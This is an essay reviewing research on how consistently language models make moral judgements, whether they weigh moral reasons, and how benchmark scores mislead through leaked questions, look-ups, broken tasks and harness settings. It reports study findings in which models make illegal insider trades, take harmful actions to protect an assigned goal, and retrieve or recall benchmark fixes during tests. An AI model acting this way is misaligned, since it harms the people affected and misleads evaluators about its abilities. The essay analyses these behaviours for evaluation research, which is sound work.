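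A model may also give a stable verdict because it recognises the test. Libert and colleagues reworded an older, published scenario in which an agent can trade on inside information. Llama 3.3 70B made the illegal trade in 0% to 88.7% of runs, depending on the wording and incidental details such as the company's name. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never did. These three may have a stable disposition against insider trading, or their training may have taught them to refuse this scenario. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because every version kept the scenario's basic structure.

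### Conflicts in the written rules

Some inconsistency may start with the developers, who publish documents that set out how a model should behave and use them in training. If two principles in such a document conflict, every possible response breaks one of them.

For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) drew pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had Claude models and o3 write requests in which the two values conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. The researchers sent more than 300,000 of these requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

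Claude 4 Opus helped score each response from 0, for strongly opposing a value, to 6, for strongly favouring it. The researchers measured disagreement about a request as

max(SD₁, SD₂),

where SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the models' scores on the two values. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

Zhang and colleagues then had Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 judge whether responses from five OpenAI models, including o3, complied with OpenAI's published specification. The judges flagged all five responses as violations or unclear cases on 1.1% of a random sample of requests, and on 5.1% of requests where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly with one another. When models respond in very different ways and every response fails, the rules may leave no acceptable option. For instance, if information is useful for legitimate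 research but could also cause harm, supplying it breaks the safety principles, and refusing breaks the principle of assuming that users have good intentions.

As with the contradictory statements about the lamp, logic doesn't determine which principle to give up. If a specification doesn't rank its principles for a particular case, small differences in training or wording could determine which one a model gives up.

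Such conflicts explain only a small part of the disagreement, since all five responses failed on about one in twenty of the disputed requests. The judges also often disagreed about what the rules meant, and pairs of them agreed on 68–77% of responses. One request was for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The judge o3 found the outline acceptable because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet considered the omission a breach of factual accuracy. Because the study compares models with one another, it can't show how consistent any single model is.

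### How the question changes the answer

A model's priorities also depend on which answers the researcher allows. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared the values that 24 models stated in general terms with those implied by their choices in dilemmas. They ranked 16 values both ways and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

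When every question had only two options, Llama 3.1 405B had a correlation of about 0.2. When the researchers let it answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because the stated ranking now used only comparisons on which the model took a side. When the dilemmas also offered those answers, the correlation fell to zero or below for many models, because they rarely chose a side and so left few comparisons for the ranking.

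The first result suggests that models don't act on their values, and the second suggests that they mostly do. Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This didn't reliably bring the models' choices closer to their rankings, and the Claude models' choices moved further away.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models with three questions about a person who witnesses a crime and might know the offender: "Is it right to report it?", "Do people report it?" and "Do you report it?" The models nearly always judged reporting to be right. They expected people to report much less often, especially when the offender was a friend or relative. Their own decisions were closer to what they judged right.

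The study treats these differences as inconsistency, but the first two questions can have different correct answers. A person can believe that reporting a burglar is right and also that most people wouldn't report their brother. A model is clearly inconsistent only when what it judges right differs from what it would do, and that gap was the smaller one.

Models' choices also depend on the form of the response, even when their underlying priorities look orderly. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) studied one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*. In short comparisons averaged over several prompts, a single scale of importance predicted 99% of the model's choices between goals, and a single scale of severity predicted 98% of its choices between harms.

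The researchers then tested the model in situations where it could keep a goal only by doing something harmful. Adding a fictional setting made the model more likely to refuse, but the riskiest conflicts stayed mostly the same. The model took harmful actions more often when it had to respond with a software command instead of free text. It took them less often when it had to discover the conflict for itself, largely because it often never reached a decision. An orderly set of preferences was therefore not enough to predict how often the model would act on them.

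### People, order effects and the wrong ideal

People are inconsistent as well. Wasson and colleagues cite Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), who found that people's moral judgements change with the order in which they read the scenarios. Wasson and colleagues don't claim that models are less consistent than people, and consider the question unsettled. A fair comparison would be difficult because someone who sees the same pair twice may remember their first answer and repeat it, whereas a model in a new conversation has no such memory. People may therefore look more consistent than they would if they judged the pair afresh each time.

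If order effects are no stronger in models than in people, those effects alone wouldn't show that models can't weigh values. The models' advice would still be unreliable, because people who ask about a dilemma usually list the options in no particular order and wouldn't expect that order to determine the answer.

Another objection is that a fixed moral ranking is the wrong ideal. Loyalty might matter more than fairness in one case and less in another. The transitivity test allows for this, because it requires only a ranking of seven particular acts, and that ranking can change from one block to the next. The objection is stronger against the averaged rankings, which give each principle the same rank in every case.

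Some values may also be impossible to compare. Breaking the patient's confidence may be neither better nor worse than leaving her brother unwarned, and not equally bad either. If so, a forced choice between them is arbitrary, and a series of arbitrary choices can form a cycle without any error of reasoning. Some models chose "equal" or "depends" whenever they could, which is some evidence that forced choices overstate how much models prefer one value to another.

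Haas and colleagues (2026) argue that a model that serves millions of people might also need to accommodate several moral outlooks. A mixture of rankings could do this better than a single one. Libert and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that training a model to maximise their scores might make it rigid.

None of these ideals justifies a verdict that depends on which option comes first. In a near-tie the effect might be harmless, like tossing a coin, but a user who sees only one answer can't tell that it was a near-tie. The effect is harder to defend when a model's choices reverse on 20 of 21 pairs after the order is swapped.

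Researchers can also avoid the dispute about ideals by stating the priorities in the prompt and scoring models on whether they follow them. In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) gave ten fairly small models (up to 26 billion parameters) 90 dilemmas with and without an explicit ranking of rules. Without a ranking, nine of the ten put avoiding direct personal harm above reducing total harm. All ten changed their choices when given a ranking, and their average scores for following it ranged from 0.84 to 0.92 out of 1.

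Those scores are less impressive than they look, because the highest-priority rules count for most of the score and a model can ignore the others and lose little. Several models didn't consistently follow even a simple order of humans before animals and animals before robots. The prompt specified that order, so the failure doesn't depend on anyone's view of morality.

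## Do models weigh moral reasons or recite them?

Language models are good at listing the considerations in a moral dilemma, and even small models cover most of those that philosophers identify. It is much less clear whether models weigh these considerations against one another, because most of the credit in the largest test is for things a response can mention without weighing them. Some models also miss morally important details that aren't pointed out in a story, and irrelevant details such as a bad smell can shift small models' judgements.

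### From noticing to deciding

Suppose the patient who wants to keep her heart condition secret from her brother complains to her doctor about the parking, mentions that he is training for a marathon, and asks about her tablets. The doctor then asks a model for advice. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, divide moral reasoning into four tasks, which here would be:

- **Noticing the relevant facts.** The brother's running matters, and the parking doesn't.
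- **Turning them into considerations.** Hard exercise can kill someone with certain heart conditions, so keeping the secret could cost him his life.
- **Weighing the considerations.** The danger counts against the patient's right to confidentiality, and it counts for less if he probably doesn't have the condition.
- **Reaching a verdict that follows.** The doctor might press the patient to tell him, and warn him herself if the patient refuses.

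A model can produce a thoughtful-sounding response without weighing the moral reasons. For example, it might write, "Confidentiality is vital, but so is the brother's safety, and the doctor should balance both with compassion." The same sentence with different nouns would fit almost any medical dilemma.

A model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) call the facsimile problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*. They distinguish moral performance, producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which Libert and colleagues describe as producing those answers for morally appropriate reasons. Training data includes many moral arguments that name the people affected, state a principle on each side and end in a measured conclusion. A model that has learned this form can apply it to a new case even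 if the reasons it writes don't determine its verdict.

Readers are poorly equipped to tell whether a model is weighing moral reasons or reciting them. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) compare the effect of fluent text to seeing faces in clouds, because coherent and responsive language suggests a mind even without other evidence of one.

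### Grading the reasoning

Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, tried to grade moral reasoning rather than verdicts. They collected 1,000 dilemmas. In some, a person wants advice, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. In others, an AI agent has to decide for itself, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

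The researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, who wrote at least 20 criteria for each dilemma and gave each criterion a weight from 3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). A second expert reviewed each set. The score is meant to run from 0 to 100, which amounts to

100 × (weight of the satisfied criteria) / (total weight),

ignoring minus signs. A response satisfies a criterion with a negative weight by avoiding what it describes. If the weights are 3, 2 and −1, a response that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the third scores 100 × 4/6, or about 67.

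The researchers used GPT-OSS 120B to grade the chains of thought of 14 reasoning models on 500 of the dilemmas, judging whether each one met each criterion. For closed models such as GPT-5, they had only summaries, which may omit steps.

| Type of criterion | Share of all criteria | Satisfied, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant considerations | 39% | 52.7% |
| Integrating them and justifying trade-offs | 24% | 47.9% |
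| Helping the person choose and act | 16% | 50.1% |
| Reasoning clearly | 13% | 53.6% |
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 8% | 81.1% |

(The last column comes from the paper's results for individual models. Its text gives lower averages for some types, such as 41.5% for trade-offs.)

Chiu and colleagues conclude that models reason much worse about morality than about mathematics and programming. Scores on four popular benchmarks, including tests of mathematics and programming, did not predict scores on *MoReBench*. One failure involving trade-offs came in a dilemma about AI chess tutors, where Gemini 2.5 Pro did not connect students' reliance on the tutors with worse results in upcoming tournaments.

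Model size didn't predict them either. The largest model was not the best in any of the five families with several sizes, and the smallest was the best in three. Chiu and colleagues suggest that small models write out steps that large ones can take internally, which gives the judge more text to credit. When they adjusted the scores for length, the largest model came first in four of the five. But Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* that this adjustment rewards short texts that satisfy the criteria without showing much reasoning.

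The scores of human experts make the models' scores hard to interpret. The researchers had experts write analyses of about 500 words for 30 of the dilemmas, and even those meant to be of high quality averaged only 0.53 in one group and 0.55 in another. The published formula gives scores from −1 to 1, but the text describes a scale from 0 to 100, so these analyses satisfied either about 77% or about 54% of the weighted criteria. On either reading, a good analysis can omit much of what another philosopher considers essential, so a model's score of 60 or 70 is not clear evidence of poor reasoning.

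In a companion test of 150 dilemmas, the models had to reason according to a named ethical theory. They averaged 66% on Kant's ethics and 65% on Bentham's utilitarianism, but only 57% on David Gauthier's contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements that self-interested people would accept. Chiu and colleagues suggest this may be because the academic literature covers the first two more, or because training favours them. If the literature explains the gap, the models' ability to apply a theory depends partly on how many examples of its use were in their training data.

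### Asking for the list

Zhu and Lazar object that *MoReBench* gave philosophers and models different tasks. The philosophers listed everything a good analysis might contain, while the models wrote an analysis, which wouldn't be expected to cover it all. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to list criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, and had the same judge check whether each of the philosophers' points appeared in the model's list.

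| Model | Philosophers' points in its list | Score of its own analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4 |

Frontier models evidently know far more of the relevant considerations than their analyses include, and so do the small models, which are older and have no thinking mode. Llama 3.1 8B captured more of the philosophers' considerations than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. On average, the frontier models led by 15 points when writing analyses but only 3 when writing lists.

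Listing moral considerations seems easy for a language model, so a high score for a list is probably weak evidence that the model weighed them. Some of the matches may also come from points that fit any dilemma, such as considering everyone affected. Researchers could find out how many by scoring each list against a different dilemma.

That is an inference from the results, and Zhu and Lazar interpret them more favourably. They conclude that small models can notice facts, turn them into considerations and weigh them. They accept that writing a list shows knowledge, while writing an analysis also requires organising it. They also accept that their method can't test whether a verdict follows from the weighing, and that it doesn't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

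Their evidence for weighing comes from a second experiment. *MoReBench* had instructed the philosophers to write criteria that most good responses would meet, whatever line of argument they took. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria against this rule and rewrote those that broke it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. In all, 44% of the criteria changed. Across 13 models, the average score for the original analyses rose from 70.9 to 89.3 under the revised criteria. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the models tested, but they gained about as much as the others.

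The rewriting exposed a fault in the benchmark, which had penalized responses for taking a different but reasonable approach. However, more general criteria are also easier to satisfy. For example, a criterion that originally required a response to mention that the friend would feel humiliated in front of her family might now require only that it consider her feelings. With the new criteria, Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, almost the same as GPT-5.4 and nearly 5 points more than Claude Sonnet 4. Either a 4-billion-parameter model weighs moral reasons about as well as the frontier models, or the test no longer measures much of the difference between them.

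The rewriting may have removed some of the parts that tested weighing. Zhu and Lazar compared philosophers' criteria with nearly equivalent criteria from models, and the same responses satisfied the models' versions more often (89.4% against 81.4%). One reason was that some of the philosophers' versions required a response to identify a consideration and also explain how it affected the overall reasoning. Zhu and Lazar treat this as poor construction, because each criterion was supposed to cover one thing, but requiring that explanation is close to testing whether a model weighs reasons.

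The models' lists also contained points missing from the philosophers' lists, about 2.3 times as many as the other way around. Many of these extra points were about how to write a good analysis. For example, 816 of the 5,748 were about connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. A model can recommend this without being able to do it. Kierans and colleagues distinguish mentioning a consideration from incorporating it into one's reasoning.

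### When nobody points out what matters

The dilemmas in most tests have already been simplified. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) point out that the writer has usually left out irrelevant details, such as the weather and the furniture, so the details that remain are there because they matter. The writer has also usually chosen words such as "steal" or "lie" that signal what is at stake, and ended with a question that forces a choice.

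Kilov and colleagues compared six models with members of the public, first on 12 published dilemmas and then on 12 new ones. For the new dilemmas, they removed morally loaded words and embedded the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Nearly 600 people in each experiment read pairs of responses and chose the better one on five aspects, including how well it identified what mattered and how well it weighted it. The researchers converted these choices into a skill value β for each model, with the public's responses at zero, so that a model beats the human response with probability

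1 / (1 + e^(−β)).

On the published dilemmas, no model did significantly worse than the public on any aspect. GPT-4o did best at identifying what mattered (β = 0.33, or 58% of comparisons won). On the new dilemmas, no model did significantly better than the public at identifying what mattered, and three did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lowest (β = −0.35, or 41% of comparisons won). Claude and Gemini 1.5 Flash were also worse at weighting the facts. The models did about as well as the public at giving reasons for the facts they had picked out and at drawing a conclusion.

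So these models had trouble mainly with noticing what mattered, although the experiment changed two things at once. The published dilemmas may have been in the models' training data, so recall could have contributed to the models' earlier advantage. The human baseline was also higher than a typical member of the public would score, because the researchers selected the best of several responses to each dilemma.

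The assessors' judgements are also a doubtful measure of moral skill, because they rated responses by professional philosophers no higher than those by the public. Either philosophers are no better at this, or the assessors couldn't tell the difference. The models are also old, and they ran on default settings, so OpenAI's o1 was probably the only one to write a long chain of thought.

### Details that should not count

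A model that weighs reasons should also ignore facts that aren't reasons. Psychologists have reported that people are more helpful when they smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tests for similar effects in Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1.

They put a short story before each dilemma, such as one about a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. The word "Later" separated the story from the dilemma. In one test, the models had to choose between two actions in at most three tokens, which left no room for a chain of thought. Some of these choices were easy, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run.

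Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing the right action in the easy cases fell by an average of more than 30 percentage points after an unpleasant story. Most of the drop had little to do with emotion. Pleasant and neutral stories also lowered Llama's scores, and the largest average difference between unpleasant and neutral stories in any model was a little over 10 points. Much of the effect on Llama seems to come from having any extra text in the prompt.

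Emotion did make some difference. In a test of whether everyday actions were wrong, Qwen3-4B was more than 15 points more likely to answer "It's wrong" after unpleasant stories than after neutral ones. The stories had no significant effect on GPT-4.1 in that test or in one based on disputes described on Reddit. In the easy dilemmas, however, unpleasant stories made GPT-4.1 somewhat less likely to choose the right action. The evidence of large shifts therefore comes from models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. One of them, Llama 3.2 3B, listed 81.2% of the philosophers' considerations in Zhu and Lazar's experiment, so even when a model can list most of what is relevant to a dilemma, irrelevant text can still change its choice.

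### Options that nobody offered

Someone who weighs two conflicting reasons may look for an action that respects both. The doctor could offer to be there when the patient tells her brother, or ask her permission to recommend a heart check to him without explaining why. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, tested whether models can produce such options. They used 307 two-option dilemmas taken from film plots and scenarios about AI agents. They added a compromise to each dilemma, along with a "reframed" option that changes the terms of the conflict, for instance by bringing in someone the original options ignored.

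Evaluators generally preferred options written by three models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 122B) to those written by people with graduate education. GPT-5's reframed options won 68% of their comparisons overall, and the human ones won 24%. On feasibility, however, each won 43–44%, so GPT-5's advantage may come partly from expressing a trade-off well rather than from finding one that would work.

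Another result suggests that models respond to how an option is written. People wrote the added options for 164 of the dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. When choosing among all four options, people and models picked an added one at these rates:

| | Written by people | Written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Average of 15 models | 41.0% | 82.0% |

If GPT-5's options were better, people should have preferred them too. The models may have favoured a familiar style, which would be pattern completion rather than weighing moral reasons. But the two columns cover different dilemmas, so Choi and colleagues don't claim that authorship caused the difference.

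In the experiment, the models were also told to write a compromise or a reframed option and given definitions of both, so the results show that they can produce one on request. The study didn't test whether a model given only the doctor's question would realise that there are options besides the two she mentions.

### Changing one reason at a time

None of these tests establishes whether a model's stated reasons determine its verdict. Kierans and colleagues distinguish two things that a test of moral reasoning could measure. One is how well a model predicts

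P(j | q, π),

the distribution of judgements j that a population π would give on a question q. The other is whether it can produce a judgement together with a justification that derives it from the principles of some ethical theory and the relevant facts. A model could do either without the other. They recommend grading the deliberation and the decision separately, which would identify good verdicts with bad arguments. But two separate grades can't show that the deliberation produced the decision.

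A more direct test would change the strength of one consideration and keep everything else the same. For example, the brother in the doctor's question could have a 1%, 10% or 50% chance of having the condition. The experimenter would record how often the model recommends warning him and how much importance it assigns to his safety. To measure importance, the experimenter could use the method of Kilov and colleagues, who had models divide 100 points among the facts they considered relevant.

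| Verdict as the risk rises | Points for the brother's safety | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts towards warning | Rise | The model may be weighing the risk |
| Shifts towards warning | Stay the same | The risk affects the verdict, but the stated reasons don't reflect it |
| Stays the same | Rise | The stated reasons don't determine the verdict, or the risk hasn't reached the tipping point |
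| Stays the same | Stay the same | The model ignores the change or considers it too small to matter |

Libert and colleagues found that models' verdicts usually shift in one direction as the stakes rise, but they scored only the verdicts, not the reasons the models gave.

Even the first row could come from a template such as "the higher the risk, the stronger the case for warning". To rule that out, the experimenter would have to vary a second consideration as well. Let p be the chance that the brother is ill, H the harm to him if he is ill and nobody warns him, and C the harm done by breaking the patient's confidence. On a simple account of weighing, the doctor should warn him when pH > C, so the tipping point is

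p = C / H.

Nobody can say what C / H ought to be, and a model that treats confidentiality as nearly absolute may have a very high tipping point. But whatever the model's values, its tipping point should rise if C does. Suppose the patient adds that her brother would tell her violent former husband where she lives. A model that weighs the two dangers should then require a greater risk to the brother before it recommends warning him. Adding an irrelevant story about a foul smell should not change the tipping point.

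The experimenter should also ask for the points and the verdict in separate conversations. Otherwise, a model could choose a verdict and then assign points to match it, and the two would correlate even if the stated reasons had no influence on the choice.

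## How do benchmarks mislead about where recall ends?

Benchmark scores overstate how much a model works out for itself when the questions appeared in its training data, or when it can look up the answers or infer them from cues. Scores are too low when the questions are faulty or the test cuts the model's reasoning short. Both errors can occur in the same benchmark, and sometimes on the same question.

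### What a score is evidence of

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) treat this as a problem of construct validity, which is how far a score supports claims about the ability a benchmark is meant to measure. For example, they consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but want more clarity when people treat its scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

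A review of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who assessed the same paper agreed only moderately.

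The choice of questions can also limit what a score means. Students take the AIME without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score therefore gives little evidence of whether the model could use the same methods with awkward numbers.

### Leaked questions

Suppose 30% of a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data. The model gets 95% of those right and 50% of the rest. Its score is

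0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 50% = 63.5%.

A model that would score 50% on new questions might score 63.5% on a benchmark of the same kind of questions if some of them had leaked into its training data. A model that had seen none of the questions and solved 60% of them would be better, but it would rank lower. To work out the 50% from the 63.5%, you would need to know which questions had leaked, and most developers don't publish their training data.

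Slot-guessing tests check for leaks without access to that data. The experimenter hides part of a published question and asks the model to restore it. In one version, the experimenter shows the model a multiple-choice question, tells it which option is correct, and asks it to fill in a wrong option that has been blanked out. Knowing the subject helps only a little, because the question writer could have chosen many other wrong answers. An exact match therefore suggests that the model has seen the question.

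Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, ran this test in March 2026 on 513 MMLU questions and six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B. They also blanked out one long word in each question. GPT-4o restored the exact wrong option 15.6% of the time and the exact word 62.1% of the time. From the models' answers, Reddy M and Karmakar flagged an average of 72.5% of the questions as memorised.

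That figure is much too high to be a contamination rate. Anyone can fill the gap in "Paris is the ___ of France" without having seen the sentence before, but the researchers compared the models with a program that picks words at random. They also flagged a question if the model restored half the words of the missing option, and options often share words. Even an exact match can be a guess, since a list containing "both", "only the first" and "only the second" probably also contains "neither". A better baseline would have been the same test on questions written after the models were trained.

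DeepSeek-R1's results look like a scoring fault. It restored no answer option exactly but had the most partial matches (76.6%), and in a related test it answered only 29.2% of the original questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%. Scoring the model's chain of thought instead of its final answer would explain all three numbers, because a long text shares words with almost any option but is never identical to one. Reddy M and Karmakar instead infer that the model had memorised the questions' meaning without their wording.

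The audit's other results are also hard to interpret. A web search found 13.8% of the questions online with their answers, so models may have seen them in training. The researchers estimated that this added about 4 points to scores by multiplying accuracy by the share of questions found online and by a fixed 0.4, so they didn't measure the effect directly. Accuracy fell when questions described things indirectly, by 7.0 points in one of the paper's tables and 11.5 in another. Indirect descriptions can also make a question harder, which could explain some of the drop.

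### Reworded copies

Training data can also contain reworded test questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for such copies in Olmo 3's published training data, covering all the data from the later stages of training and 1% of the pretraining data. They found reworded copies of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 75.9% of the CodeForces programming problems they checked. Developers' usual filters look mainly for matching text, and the best one removed only 6.5% of the copies.

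The researchers then fine-tuned three small models on 10,000 examples, including 500 reworded copies of questions from half of MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. On the other half, these models scored 10–11 points higher than models fine-tuned on clean data, though for Olmo 3, more than half of that gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse. The number of copies per question matched the researchers' estimate for real training data, but copies from this one benchmark made up 5% of the examples, which may exaggerate the effect.

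Keeping some questions secret is therefore not enough, because a model can learn a benchmark's templates from the public ones. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar point about school mathematics. A model that has seen three such problems may have to reason through the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may solve the next by pattern completion.

The extra skill was often narrow. Olmo 3's scores on a detective-story test stayed flat, though they were little better than chance. But in another experiment, training on reworded MBPP problems raised Olmo 3's score on HumanEval, a different programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%.

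Detecting contamination is harder in reasoning models. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked solutions to half the questions in six benchmarks, which raised its average score by 8.8 points compared with clean training. At first, the best detector scored a leaked question higher than an unleaked one 89% of the time. After a short round of reinforcement learning on clean problems, detection became less accurate, although about 5 points of the inflation remained. When they instead trained finished reasoning models on leaked questions, most detectors did little better than guessing, because the models had also become more confident on similar questions they had not seen.

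### Looking up the answer

Models with software tools can also find answers during the test. SWE-Bench Pro tests whether models can change real software projects correctly. In an analysis described by the software vendor Hyrax (2026), the programming-tool company Cursor found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions used a fix the model had found in the project's history or on the web. When Cursor blocked access to both, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

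The retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of the first score, but blocking access lowered the score by only 14. The model could therefore work out or remember most of those fixes without looking them up. Retrieving an answer doesn't show that a model couldn't have derived it. Even so, retrieval made the benchmark unreliable enough that Artificial Analysis dropped it from its rankings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

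### Answers without the instructions

A model may also answer from cues that have little to do with the task. To check, an experimenter can remove the information the task requires and see if accuracy falls to chance. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), researchers at Zhejiang University did this with Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Its training data contained more than 10 million decisions by 60,000 people, according to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*

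The Zhejiang researchers used the four tasks on which Centaur predicted people best, and changed the text it received in three ways. They deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the participants' choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to always output J. They measured how much probability Centaur assigned to the choices people had made. With no instructions or false ones, it still outperformed specialised psychological models on all four tasks. With only the choices, it outperformed them on two.

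They conclude that Centaur doesn't understand the instructions and relies on statistical cues. But some of those cues are legitimate evidence about people. Someone who has pressed J five times in a row may well press it again, and a good predictor should use that. The false instruction was also a poor test of understanding, because the record of choices soon showed that the participants weren't obeying it. Centaur did significantly worse in all three conditions than with the original text, so its predictions did depend on that text. Still, the experiment shows that Centaur can predict choices well without using the instructions, so its accuracy is not evidence that it understands them.

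### Broken questions

Faulty questions can make a model look less able than it is. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from Python projects, and a solution counts only if it passes tests that the model can't see. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of those tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. In one task, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail.

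GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which can be a sign of recall. One task's tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description didn't explicitly ask for. A valid fix without it would fail, so remembering the original fix gave a model an advantage. In its chain of thought, GPT-5.2 mentioned that the parameter had been added around version 4.1 of the software. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes from memory, and Gemini could do this when given only the task's identifier.

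OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that advice after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated review with human checks found 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, and engineers put the figure at 34.1%. The independent audit *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found 15–24% unsolvable.

Frontier models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 200 of the 731 tasks are broken, as the automated review found, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least 56 of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes, and a model may be able to pass others by recalling or looking up the original fix.

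Inflation and deflation can cancel out. Suppose that 27 of every 100 questions in the earlier example are impossible and that none of these leaked. The model then scores 28.5 points from the leaked questions and 21.5 from the 43 sound, unseen ones, for a total of 50%. This matches its success rate on sound, unseen questions, though more than half of the score comes from leaked ones.

Private mathematics problems can be faulty too. After a review in June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 of FrontierMath's 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Scores rose but rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's announcement. The faulty version therefore ranked models reasonably well but understated all the models' abilities.

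### Limits on the model's working

A model can also fail because the test doesn't let it finish. FrontierMath allows 1,000,000 tokens per problem and requires an answer once the model has used 660,000. The limit may be reasonable, but a wrong answer submitted because of it is weak evidence that the problem was beyond the model.

Turning thinking mode off is a stricter limit, and many of the failures on riddles, chess positions and moral choices come from this setting or one close to it. Running the same questions with thinking on can help researchers find the cause. If the failure disappears, the model may have been able to work out the answer but fell back on a pattern when it had no room to reason. This isn't proof, because a longer chain of thought also gives the model more chances to recall something. If the failure persists, lack of room is a less likely cause.

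Settings with the same name can have different effects in different tests. With thinking off, a model that must give a one-word answer has almost no room to write out its reasoning, but in a game of several hundred moves it may be able to build on what it wrote earlier.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple two-dimensional games that come without instructions. A model has to try out moves, work out the rules and the goal, and then reach that goal. For each level, the score compares the number of actions the model takes with the median number taken by people who completed the level.

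In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra on the same set of hidden games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came mainly from the harness, the software around the model. The Standard harness lets the model write notes and carry them forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

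OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With both problems fixed, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

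ARC Prize tested Astra at every level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with the maximum. A researcher would conclude that reasoning effort matters a great deal if they used only the Standard harness, but hardly at all if they used only the adapter.

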